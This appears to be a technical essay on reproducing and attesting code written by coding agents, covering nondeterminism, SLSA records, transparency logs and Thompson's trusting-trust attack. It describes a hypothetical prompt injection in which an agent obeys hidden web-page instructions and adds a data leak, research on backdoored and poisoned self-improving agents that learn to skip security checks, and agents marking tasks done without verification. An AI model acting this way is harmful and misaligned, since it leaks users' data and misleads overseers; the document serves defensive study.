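source = F(s, w, h, r, b, e)

Here w is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), h is the harness with its instructions and settings, r is the random draws, b is the order in which the computer does its arithmetic, and e is everything the agent reads from the outside world while it works. A user who pastes the whenwords prompt into an agent twice keeps s the same, but any of the others may change.

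**Random draws.** A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the choice varies. Suppose the model is naming the first parameter of `timeago`, and the only plausible names are `timestamp`, with a score of 2, and `ts`, with a score of 1. The model picks `timestamp` 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the token with the higher score approaches 100%.

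Small differences add up because the model chooses each token based on its earlier output. If two runs had a 99.9% chance of agreeing at each token, they would produce the same 2,000-token program only about 14% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). For 10,000 tokens, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

**The order of arithmetic.** Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but the output can still vary. Computers round the results of calculations with fractions, so the order of additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model provider's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how many people are using the service, can change how the processor groups its additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference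 can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the program may then differ.

**Model updates.** Providers often offer a model under both a dated name, which always refers to the same version, and a general name, such as `gpt-4o`, which refers to the current version. With the general name, the weights can change without the user doing anything. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 open-source programs that call language models. It found that 72 (36%) didn't fix the model version and 73 left the temperature at its default, which can also change. Not all of these programs are coding agents, but a user who wants repeatable output from an agent needs to fix the same settings. Updating the harness can have a similar effect if it changes the instructions that the model reads before the user's prompt.

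An agent that checks the date, searches the web or installs a package gets results that depend on when it does so. If it installs the newest version of a testing library for whenwords, it may get a different version next week, see a different error message, and edit the code differently. Even a perfectly repeatable model would then give different output, because its input would have changed. This is the same problem as grep's translations, except that an agent decides for itself what to look up.

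### Making the model repeatable

Researchers have largely solved the arithmetic problem, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reviews their work. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed that changes in batch size were the main reason models gave different answers at temperature zero. Its engineers rewrote the three operations responsible so that they always add numbers in the same order, regardless of batch size. The model Qwen3-8B then gave bit-for-bit identical output in 1,000 repeated runs.

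The slowdown was about 61.5%. The team behind SGLang, an open-source program for running models, later reduced it to about 34%. LLM-42 avoids slowing down every request. Its server generates text the usual fast way, then verifies the result and corrects any part that does not match. The extra work is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable output, so a provider could offer repeatable output to users generating software without slowing down everyone's chats.

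Repeatable arithmetic doesn't stop a provider from replacing the model, and it doesn't affect what the agent reads from the internet. Results can also depend on the hardware. Hatta notes that the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, do not generally guarantee identical training results across different types of graphics processor or versions of their software. Someone repeating an agent's run may therefore need the same kind of machine as well as the same model.

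The biggest obstacle is that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models private. Reproducible builds are useful because unconnected people can repeat them, but nobody outside the company can run such a model themselves. A user can send the same request again and get the same code, but only from the company whose work they are trying to check. If someone had tampered with the model, it would repeat the tampered output just as reliably. The company may also withdraw the model, and then nobody outside it can repeat the run.

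Published weights make independent checking possible. Hatta proposes that neutral organisations rerun open models and publish hashes of the results, much as Debian's rebuilders do for packages, and considers small models especially suitable. Checking per-user builds this way would take a lot of computation, because each user's copy needs its own check. Recompiling whenwords takes seconds, but regenerating it takes as much computation as generating it the first time.

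Identical output wouldn't show that the code is right either. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a short function from C to Python that adds 1 to a whole number, and all three gave the same answer. But C doesn't define what happens when the result is too large for its integer type, whereas Python produces a larger number. None of the answers included a note about this difference. Whether it matters depends on what the original programmer intended, and repeating the translation can't reveal that.

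### Regenerating, replaying and freezing

When people talk about reproducing what an agent built, they may mean one of three things.

*Regenerating* means running the agent again from the specification and getting identical code. This is the hardest, because all six arguments of F have to stay the same. If independent people can do it, they can confirm that this agent produces this code from this specification, but they still have to check whether the code satisfies the specification.

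*Replaying* a stored session means taking the model's replies and the results of its commands from a record instead of calling the model and running the commands again. The harness then makes the same edits and produces the same files. This works even if the provider has withdrawn the model. It also helps with traceability, because an investigator can see which web page or error message came before a particular change.

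But someone could write a false record that leads to the same files. Reproducible Builds quotes a similar point about stored logs that Colin Winter made on its mailing list. If rules only require organisations to keep logs, an auditor has to trust the organisation being audited not to have altered them. Signed records can make such changes easier to detect.

*Freezing* means saving the generated source code and compiling it reproducibly. The user also keeps the exact versions of its dependencies, the compiler version and the build commands, so rebuilding the program doesn't involve the agent. Of the three approaches, only this one needs nothing new, since the techniques that Debian uses work equally well on code that an agent wrote.

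A NanoClaw owner who has recorded the versions of the core and the published skills needs to freeze only the code an agent wrote for their copy.

### A frozen copy of whenwords

Suppose Codex writes a Rust version of whenwords and the user freezes it. The user compiles the source on one machine, a friend compiles it on another, and they compare hashes. The table lists some things that could have gone wrong and whether the comparison would reveal them.

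| What went wrong | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Malware altered the compiled file on the user's machine | Hashes differ |
| The user's compiler inserts malicious code, but the friend's does not | Hashes differ |
| `timeago` switches to "1 minute ago" at 50 seconds instead of 45 | Hashes match |
| The code sends every timestamp to a stranger's server | Hashes match |
| The agent read an outdated copy of SPEC.md | Hashes match |

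The comparison reveals tampering between the source and the program. It cannot reveal a mistake the agent made earlier, because both machines start from the agent's finished source. Only the 125 conformance tests check whether that source follows SPEC.md, and their coverage is partial.

A Ruby version has no compiled file to compare, so the friend can only confirm that both machines have the same source files and the same interpreter.

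Reproducible compilation is also less valuable here than it is for Debian. Debian's rebuilders check files that someone else compiled, which protects everyone who installs the package. The owner of a per-user build has often compiled it on their own machine, and strangers have little reason to rebuild a program that only one person uses. The main benefit is traceability. An owner who has kept every version can recreate, for example, the exact program that put a wrong date on an invoice. But each time the agent regenerates the library, the owner has a new program to freeze, and any review of the old code no longer applies.

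### Whether the project runs on another machine

Freezing also assumes that the saved files are complete enough for someone else to build and run the program. In December 2025, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues tested this in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* by giving the same 100 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which produced 300 projects. The tasks included web scraping, data analysis, machine learning and web servers, with 40 in Python, 35 in JavaScript and 25 in Java. Each prompt told the agent to make the project "100% reproducible" and asked for complete code, a list of all dependencies with their versions, and brief instructions.

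The researchers then tried each project on a cloud machine running Ubuntu Linux, which they reset to the same 91 installed packages before every test. They installed only what the agent had listed. A project passed if it ran without anyone fixing the code or adding a package.

Of the 300 projects, 205 passed (68.3%). The language made a large difference:

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All projects |
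|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 32 of 40 | 21 of 35 | 20 of 25 | 73% |
| Gemini | 40 of 40 | 25 of 35 | 7 of 25 | 72% |
| Codex | 35 of 40 | 19 of 35 | 6 of 25 | 60% |
| All agents | 89.2% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 68.3% |

Missing dependencies caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Mistakes in the code, such as wrong file paths and malformed configuration files, caused 50. Another 16 projects were too malformed to process, and the remaining 19 failed because of version conflicts, system incompatibilities or other problems.

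These agents date from 2025, and current ones are much better at programming, so the overall pass rate would probably be higher today. Vangala and colleagues also suggest that agents test their projects in a clean environment and correct them before handing them over, which many users could ask for now. With the whenwords prompt, the agent already runs tests until they pass, but it runs them on the user's machine, where already installed software can hide a missing dependency.

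Running in a clean environment is a much weaker property than bit-for-bit reproduction. The researchers did not test whether an agent would write the same project twice, or whether two builds of one project would be identical. Two people could both run a project successfully with different versions of its dependencies, and one of those versions could contain a backdoor.

A program can load many more packages than it lists, because packages depend on other packages. One machine-learning project in the study listed three and loaded 52 when it ran. The study gives inconsistent averages for the ratio of loaded to listed packages (for Python, 2.5 in one place and 12.3 in another), but the example shows why a short list of dependencies doesn't determine everything that will run. Vangala and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of every package, including the indirect ones. Given F-Droid's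 experience with missing dependencies, an owner who expects to rebuild a program years later should probably keep copies of the packages too.

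## Signed records of how a copy was built

Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can repeat a session with those companies' private models, but someone can record the session. An attestation is a signed statement that identifies a program, what went into it and the system that made it. The signer computes the signature from the statement's exact text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the statement has changed since signing.

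A valid signature shows who signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that the statement may still be false or leave out something relevant. The value of a record therefore depends on who signs it and how much of the build they could observe.

### A record for one copy of whenwords

Two existing formats cover most of what such a record needs. in-toto records each step in making a program, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that uses in-toto's format and defines the fields for describing a build.

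The table adapts SLSA's fields to a hypothetical session in which Claude Code writes a Rust version of whenwords. The hashes are invented and shortened, and the model name comes from an example by Kainan and Hershman.

| SLSA field | Entry |
|---|---|
| `subject` (the result) | Generated source, `5e1c…` |
| `buildType` (the kind of process) | A coding agent implements a specification |
| `externalParameters` (the user's choices) | Breunig's installation prompt, with "Rust" and the folder `src/whenwords` filled in |
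| `internalParameters` (the platform's settings) | Temperature; harness instructions, `e84d…` |
| `resolvedDependencies` (the inputs) | SPEC.md, `9c41…`; tests.yaml, `27fe…`; Claude Code's version and hash; model `claude-opus-4-8-20260701`; each package and web page the agent fetched, with its hash |
| `builder` | The system that ran the session and wrote this record |
| `metadata` | Start and finish times |
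| `byproducts` (useful leftovers) | Log of all prompts, tool calls and results, `c3b9…`; report that all tests passed on source `5e1c…`, `41d7…` |

The hash of tests.yaml matters because "all tests passed" can refer to different sets of tests. Breunig counted 125 tests in January 2026, while *The Spec Driven Development Triangle* (March 2026) mentions about 750. The record can identify the model only by name because its weights are private. Even at its highest level, SLSA treats the list of inputs as "best effort", so a valid record can omit an input such as a web page.

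A second record covers compilation, with source `5e1c…` as its input and the compiled library as its output. Because the same source hash appears in both records, a reader can trace the library back through the source to SPEC.md. If both records are true, a reviewer who has read source `5e1c…` knows that the compiled library came from it, without having to rebuild the library.

### The owner, the model provider or a build service

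The simplest signer is a program on the user's own machine, where the agent normally works. Under SLSA's *Build* levels, a copy built there cannot rise above level 1, which requires a record of the build, though this record is "trivial to bypass or forge". Level 2 requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the record.

Even if the owner is honest, an agent that can run commands may be able to edit the log or use the signing key. Kainan and Hershman's design keeps both out of reach of the agent's tools, but they have not reported running it. With that separation, the owner's signature helps an owner who wants to know months later which code ran, but it is weak evidence for anyone else, such as an employer who wants to know how the copy was built.

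The model provider could sign what its model returned. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a working prototype that attaches to each answer a signature over hashes of the request and the response. For answers that arrive in pieces, a chain of hashes shows whether any piece is missing or out of order. This would help people who reach a model through an intermediary. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, in which 45.83% of the tested endpoints failed a check of the model's identity.

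Guan's signature does not prove which weights produced the answer or whether the provider added hidden instructions. The provider also cannot tell whether an agent ran the whenwords tests on the user's machine, because it receives only the text that the harness sends back.

A build service could run the whole session on its own machines and sign the record. At SLSA level 2, the build steps may be able to reach the service's signing credentials. Level 3 requires the service to prevent that and to stop one build from influencing another. Anyone relying on the record must then trust the service's software, hardware and staff, all of which SLSA's `builder` field covers. Users would also have to work differently, since they normally run Breunig's prompt in a project on their own machine.

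### Hardware that isolates the build

Some processors can isolate a build from the company that operates the machine. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, use processors from AMD and Intel that encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, so that the operator's software cannot read it. A Kettle build works as follows:

1. The processor computes a hash of everything the virtual machine loads at the start, from firmware to applications. This hash is called the launch measurement.
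2. Kettle builds the program inside the virtual machine and writes a SLSA record.
3. Kettle gives the processor a hash of that record. The processor includes it in a report with the launch measurement and signs the report with a key that traces back to AMD or Intel.
4. A reader checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and compares the hashes of the record and the program.

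The reader does not have to repeat the build, but needs to know the correct launch measurement. Arko and Asad therefore made the virtual machine reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it from public source and compute the measurement. The method still depends on a reproducible build, but one reproducible virtual machine can be used for many programs that nobody can reproduce.

The reader still has to trust the processor's maker, its firmware and the cryptography. Arko and Asad exclude attacks by someone who physically holds the machine, so the method suits a data centre better than a computer in the owner's home. They also describe an earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues that runs the build in a sandbox inside the virtual machine, so that the build cannot interfere with the program recording it. Kettle does not yet have this sandbox, which is more important when a coding agent decides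 for itself which commands to run.

The harness could run inside such a virtual machine, but a private model would normally run on its provider's servers. The signed report would then cover the messages to and from the model, but not how the provider produced the answers. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) reports a small feasibility test of a related method, which puts a hash of the agent's result into a signed report on the state of the machine, so that an attacker could not substitute another result without invalidating the report. The test identified the model by a label instead of a hash of its weights. It was meant to show that the method works, not that the hardware is secure.

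### Recording the agent's steps

Detailed records of agent sessions are small and quick to check. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, processed 45 real sessions from one developer's workstation, with 20,577 tool calls between April and October 2026. Their record took up 15.2 MB, a fifth the size of the raw transcripts, and a laptop checked its integrity in 0.34 seconds.

They also found that what an agent requests or reports can differ from what happened. Of 3,548 edits that agents requested, 40 failed or never finished, so a log of requests alone would include changes that never happened. An estimated 23.4% of the exchanges in which an agent edited code ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, 186 of them (57.8%) without any check in between. The sessions came from one developer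 and may not be typical, and the researchers used hand-written rules to decide what counted as a check. Still, the finding matters for whenwords because an agent could edit the code again after it passes every test. The record above guards against this by linking the test report to the hash of the final source.

Other projects record the reasons for individual pieces of code. *TraceCoder* (2026) describes a database that stores which test failure led to each change. In *AuditCoder*, by Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026), agents divide a task into parts before writing any code, and each part gets an identifier that stays with its code, checks and repairs. Across 200 programming tasks, an average of 97.25% of the final records for individual parts contained the code, its intended behaviour, the origin of its inputs and the results of its checks. All 44 attempted repairs followed the system's rule for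 keeping or undoing a change. But a nearly complete record does not guarantee a working program, since 22 of the 200 programs failed the hidden tests.

### Public append-only logs

Khan and Kumar K S protect their record with a chain of hashes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th event, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old event changes every later hash. In a test, the researchers changed one event in the middle of the real record, and the check detected it.

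The hash chain reveals a changed event only if the person checking already knows what the last hash should be. Writing the whole chain took 0.45 seconds, so someone who controls the file could change an event and recompute every later hash almost at once.

A public append-only log, also called a transparency log, keeps the hash where the owner cannot change it. The operator arranges all entries in a tree of hashes with a single hash at the top. To prove that a log of n entries contains a given entry, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. Independent monitors save the top hash from time to time and check that each new version of the log extends the old one. If the operator removes an entry or shows different logs to different people, the monitors can detect this by comparing what they have saved.

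Sigstore is a widely used signing service. Kainan and Hershman explain that it issues short-lived keys tied to identities people already have, such as an email address, and records the signatures in a public log.

The maintainer of a shared package can watch the log for releases they did not make, and a warning then helps every user. For a per-user build, the log mainly shows that the record existed by a certain date and has not changed since. An owner can still sign a false record, which then stays in the public log permanently.

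### Zero-knowledge compilation

A mathematical proof can replace trust in whoever ran the compiler. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, February 2026) presents a working system. The two sides first agree on a compiler, identified by its hash. The compiler then runs inside a virtual machine that turns every instruction and memory access into equations and uses them to compute a proof that this compiler produced this output from this source. Anyone can check the proof without access to the machine that made it. "Zero-knowledge" refers to an optional ability to keep the computation's internal data secret, which this use does not need.

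Ron and Monperrus compiled 200 randomly generated C programs, 31 source files from OpenSSL and 21 from libsodium, another encryption library. They also tried swapping the compiler, altering the source, altering the output and reusing an old proof, and verification correctly failed each time.

The cost is high. These are the results for the 200 random programs:

| | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
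| Source file | 2.4 KB | 83 KB |
| Ordinary compilation | 0.009 s | 0.067 s |
| Compilation with proof | 79 s | 979 s |
| Checking the proof | 50 s | 69 s |
| Size of proof and output | 2.8 MB | 114 MB |

In Ron and Monperrus's tests, compiling with a proof took about 8,600 times as long as ordinary compilation, and checking a proof took more than 5,000 times as long. For programs this small, a reader who has the compiler would do better to recompile and compare the results, provided the build is reproducible. A proof is more useful if the build is not reproducible or the reader cannot run the tools. It could also save time on large programs, because checking time grew little with program size. But Ron and Monperrus used ChibiCC, a teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines that handles only part of the C language, and their proofs do not cover the last step, from assembly code to a finished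 program.

The same method is far from practical for the agent's step. The longest compilation with a proof took about 15,000 times as long as the longest ordinary one. At that ratio, ten minutes of work on one processor would take about 100 days to prove, and a large language model does far more arithmetic than one processor can do in ten minutes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) calls a proof over a model's entire calculation the strongest software-only evidence that the declared model ran. Such a proof could keep the weights secret if the provider published a hash of them. But the test results and web pages that the agent reads would enter the proof as inputs, and the proof would still be valid if they were false.

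### An accurate record of harmful code

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files under the names of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. All of them came with validly signed build records. SLSA (2026) describes how the attack worked:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automatic check ran their code with the repository's own privileges.
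2. Their code placed altered packages in a cache that TanStack's release process later used.
3. During the release, the altered packages read a login token from memory. The attackers used it to sign and publish their files.

The records correctly named TanStack's repository, its release process and GitHub's build machine. Records from npm, the JavaScript package registry, reach only level 2, although several reports described these as level 3. A level 3 service has to prevent both the poisoned cache and access to the signing credentials. An independent rebuild could also have revealed the attack, if the build was reproducible.

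A better build service would have stopped that attack, but an attack can succeed even when the service does everything right. In one hypothetical case, a level 3 service runs Claude Code on isolated hardware to build whenwords in Rust. The agent looks up how Rust handles months and finds a web page with hidden instructions for coding agents. It follows them and adds a line to `timeago` that sends every timestamp to a stranger's server. All 125 tests pass. The service records the page, the prompt, the tool calls and the source, and enters the signed record in a public log. A reader who checks the signature and every hash finds nothing wrong, because every entry is accurate.

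The record gives full traceability here. Once someone notices the leak, an investigator can identify the exact code and the web page behind it. The record also supports correspondence because it links the running library to that source. Its only evidence of conformance is the test report. It contains no finding about hidden behaviour, although someone who reads the log or the source might discover the added line.

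Automatic rules can catch some problems using an honest record. An owner could reject any session that fetched a page from outside an approved list, which would have caught this example. Both TanStack runs that published malicious files ended in failure, because a test detected a problem after the files were released. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. But a rule can only catch warning signs that someone anticipated, and an agent can write harmful code by mistake in a session with no warning signs.

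### The privacy cost of publishing sessions

If owners published their session logs, other people could search them for bad web pages or suspicious commands, but the logs may also contain secrets. Khan and Kumar K S found text resembling passwords or keys in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Of those records, 44 were people's prompts, 654 were the agent's messages and 628 were the details of tool calls, so removing the prompts would not make a log safe to publish.

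Their own record contains none of these strings because it leaves out prompts, messages, commands and file contents. That also makes it less useful to an investigator, who can see that an agent ran a command but not which one.

Owners can instead publish a hash of the log and keep the log private. If they later show the log to an auditor, the auditor can check it against the hash. An outsider could guess short or predictable text and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the owner should add random characters to such text before hashing. *Attestable Audit* (2026) applies a similar idea to proprietary software. Isolated hardware builds the program and signs a report containing hashes of the source, the build settings and the result, while the source and the program stay private.

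A whenwords session should contain little private information beyond a user name and some folder names, so its owner could probably publish the log after a quick check. A session that customises NanoClaw may include messages, contacts and passwords for other services, so its owner has good reason to publish only a hash, which doesn't let strangers search the log itself.

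## Trusting the builder, from Thompson's compiler to coding agents

A signed build record can name the coding agent that wrote a program, but anyone who accepts the record still has to trust that agent. Compiler users have the same problem. In 1984, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can put a backdoor into other programs even when the source code of both the compiler and those programs is clean.

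### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with two harmless tricks. The first is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. It stores most of its text as data and prints that data twice, first as the data itself and then as the code that follows. The program can include any amount of extra code, which it also copies.

The second trick makes a compiled program retain something that its source no longer contains. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version has to compile the next. Suppose they want C to accept `\v` as the symbol for a vertical tab, character number 11. The existing compiler rejects `\v`, so they first write the number 11 in the compiler's source, compile it, and install the result. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v` and compile again. Every later compiled version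 still contains the number, even though the source no longer does.

The attack combines the two tricks:

1. Thompson adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the source of `login`, the program that checks passwords. When the compiler translates `login`, this code makes it accept an extra password that Thompson knows.
2. Thompson adds a second piece of code, which recognises the source of the compiler. When the compiler translates itself, this piece inserts both changes, using the self-copying trick.
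3. Thompson compiles the altered source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official one.
4. Thompson deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of `login` and the compiler is now clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the attack. Recompiling doesn't help, because the only compiler available is the altered one, which puts both changes back. In audit terms, correspondence fails even though everybody followed the build instructions exactly. Thompson adds that an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode could carry the same attack and would be even harder to check.

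Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document on Multics, an early time-sharing system, but could not find the reference. *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) was that document, and it describes a "compiler trap door" designed to survive a complete recompilation of the system. Most of the innermost part of Multics was written in the language PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. The report gave the idea only a few lines, according to Multicians, a website on the system's history.

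Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying stopped working, and Thompson does not know whether they ever understood what they had found. Attackers have since used simpler versions. In 2015 a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building apps, added malicious code to apps even though the developers' own source was clean, as in Thompson's attack. One security company estimated that it affected more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps.

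### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

For two decades there was no practical way to detect Thompson's attack. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops one from a few sentences that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Let A be the compiler under suspicion, as a compiled file, and let s be the text that its makers say is its source. T is a second compiler from somewhere else, and c(s, X) is the file that results from compiling s with compiler X. For a compiler that normally compiles itself, the procedure is:

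1. Check that c(s, A) = A, so that the compiler can reproduce itself.
2. Compute B₁ = c(s, T).
3. Compute B₂ = c(s, B₁).
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ and A will normally contain different instructions, because T and A translate differently. They may even run on different types of processor. But if A really came from s, both are translations of s and must behave the same way, which for a compiler means giving the same output for the same input. B₁ therefore turns s into the same file that A would produce, which is A itself.

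Thompson's compiler passes step 1 because it reproduces itself exactly, including the hidden code, but it fails step 4. T presumably does not add the hidden code to B₁, so B₁ translates s as written, and B₂ lacks the two changes that A contains. If an older version with source s′ built the compiler, the tester compiles s′ with T in step 2 and s with the result in step 3.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

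- T must not contain hidden code that affects this compilation in the same way as any hidden code in A. T can be slow, or even malicious in other respects.
- T must give the same meaning as A does to every construct that s uses.
- The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, although T need not be.
- The tester must have the source, and must know the options and libraries that went into A.

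Wheeler formally proved that the method works under these assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first presented in 2005) recommends a T that A has never compiled, even when T was new, and that is ideally older than A. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to put the same hidden code into T as well. The defender can choose T after the attack has happened, use several different compilers, or write one and keep it secret.

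As with any rebuild, a match shows only that A corresponds to s, so someone still has to read s for backdoors. Wheeler mentions that in 2016 people discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not normally detect this, because the code that adds the calls can be part of the compiler's real source.

### Building up from a small seed

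Users can also avoid starting from a large compiler. They start with a seed, a program so small that a person can inspect its compiled form directly. They use the seed to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source, then use each tool to build the next until they have a full compiler. Thompson's hidden code would have to be in the seed, where someone would see it, or in the source of a later step.

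GNU Mes, a small C compiler and interpreter, serves this purpose for the operating system GNU Guix. It has helped halve the size of the unreadable seeds that Guix starts from, and its developers eventually want to build the whole system from source. Monperrus cites a similar project for the language OCaml, in which a minimal, auditable compiler builds the full industrial one.

The two approaches also work together. Developers compiled Mes on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC and got a bit-for-bit identical Mes compiler each time. Wheeler welcomes the result but notes that the tests were not very diverse, since all three used GCC and many of the same system components. The developers later repeated the test with another compiler, tcc.

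### The same assumptions for a coding agent

Suppose a whenwords user wants to check Claude Code this way, with Codex as T. The harness is an ordinary program, so anyone with its source could check its compiled form using the methods above, but the model is harder to check.

Determinism is difficult but not hopeless, because a model can give repeatable output if its operator controls the arithmetic, the random draws and everything the agent reads. But double-compiling also relies on s fixing which bytes the compiler must produce from a given input. A specification for a coding agent may require it to read a task, call a model and edit files, but it does not fix which code the agent must write for `timeago`. Codex could build an agent that satisfies the specification and still writes a different `timeago` from Claude Code's. B₂ would then differ from A even if everyone was honest, so a mismatch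 would not be evidence of tampering.

To rebuild a model from source, outsiders would need its training data, the training program, and all the settings and random choices made during training, which together correspond to s. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish these for their main models. Published weights are not a substitute, because they correspond to the compiled file A. Even an outsider with the full training data would need enormous computing power to repeat the training, and different hardware could still produce different weights.

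There is also no readable seed from which to build a coding agent. A programmer can explain every instruction in a few hundred bytes of machine code, but nobody can read the numbers in even a small language model that way. Researchers have trained hidden triggers into coding models, and *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports that no established procedure can certify that a downloaded model has none.

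**An independent second tool.** This assumption looks the easiest to satisfy, because users can choose among several companies' agents. An employee who sabotaged Anthropic's model would not affect OpenAI's. But the first tool must also have played no part in building the second. An agent that Claude Code wrote would be a poor check on Claude Code, for the same reason that Wheeler prefers a trusted compiler, T, that the compiler under test, A, has never compiled.

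### An agent that rebuilds itself

In a March 2026 experiment by Monperrus, Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, built an agent from a 926-word specification that a language model had written. The agent then rebuilt itself from the same specification. The experiment shows what we can and cannot learn about a builder from an agent that has rebuilt itself.

Monperrus compares this to a compiler that compiles itself, and calls the agent a fixed point of the process. The comparison is loose, because a compiler that reproduces itself outputs an identical file, and a program can quickly confirm that the two files match. The two agents here are equal only in that both passed a manual check against the specification.

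Even an identical file would not show that the model is sound. Suppose that both generations call the same model M, and write it as a separate argument:

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code, M)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀, M)

Now suppose M has a fault that makes it add a harmful line whenever it writes code for connecting to the internet. M adds the line to agent₀, then adds it to agent₁ when agent₀ uses M to write the next generation. Comparing the two files won't reveal the line, because both contain it. Someone who reads either file might notice the line and delete it, but M still has the fault and will add the line again in the next generation.

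Thompson needed the self-copying trick because recompiling the compiler replaces the file that holds the hidden code. Regenerating an agent replaces only the harness and leaves the model in place, usually on its provider's servers. A fault in the model therefore persists through every regeneration without copying itself. It is also easier to remove from new builds than Thompson's, because agents stop writing it once the provider switches to a model without the fault. Existing builds still contain it.

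Monperrus warns that a compromise in the model's weights, the provider's service or the machine where the agent runs could spread silently through every generation, and recommends pinning the model version, running the generation in a controlled environment and logging everything. These measures help an investigator find all the copies that a bad model wrote, but they do not detect the fault, because a faulty model will keep making the same fault when its version is pinned.

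A better test would be to build agent₁ again with another company's model and look for suspicious differences between the two files. Monperrus's agent allows this because the user can choose the model and the address of the service that runs it. But the files would differ in hundreds of harmless ways, so a person or another model would have to decide which differences matter.

### Agents that learn a bad habit

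A fault can also persist in the harness if an agent edits its own tools and instructions. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested this in September with three research systems: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each works in rounds. The agent attempts practice tasks, an automatic test scores its answers, and the agent uses the results to propose and make changes to itself. The changed version enters the next round. The underlying model stays the same throughout.

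The imagined attacker controls only the practice tasks, perhaps by publishing a benchmark that other people adopt. Roesner and Kohno wrote tasks on which insecure code scored better than secure code. In the main experiment, the insecure code skipped the check that an encrypted web connection leads to the right server, which lets someone in between read or change the traffic.

After four to twelve rounds, each agent solved ten ordinary programming tasks three times. None of the tasks called for insecure code or hinted at it.

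| System | Model | Insecure solutions in each run |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, with altered instructions | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |
| DGM, with altered instructions | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| DGM, with altered instructions | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30; 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30; 30 of 30 |

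In eight comparison runs with clean practice tasks, the agents wrote no insecure solutions, so the models' ordinary habits do not explain the result. The contamination also carried over to larger tasks in which the web connection was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's location, where contaminated agents wrote insecure code in 10 to 15 of 15 attempts. A second weakness, skipping the signature check on digitally signed data, spread less evenly. It appeared in 43 of 48 solutions with DGM, 35 with Hyperagents and 15 with SICA.

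The attack failed in several settings. Roesner and Kohno could not make it work on the original DGM, whose instructions tell the agent to look for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. They had to change those instructions first, which a real attacker in their scenario could not do. Even then, gpt-oss-120b created an insecure tool in one run but never used it. Sonnet 4.5 refused to make the insecure behaviour the default in DGM, but adopted it in the other two systems. Roesner and Kohno also dropped three of their five original weaknesses after early tests, and a fourth, an explicit backdoor, mostly failed. The experiments sometimes changed the system and the model together, so they can't fully separate the effects of each.

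Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system and ran further rounds with different practice tasks. Each figure is the number of ordinary solutions, out of 30, that were insecure after those rounds.

| Further practice | DGM | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tasks of the same kind | 28 | 30 | 30 |
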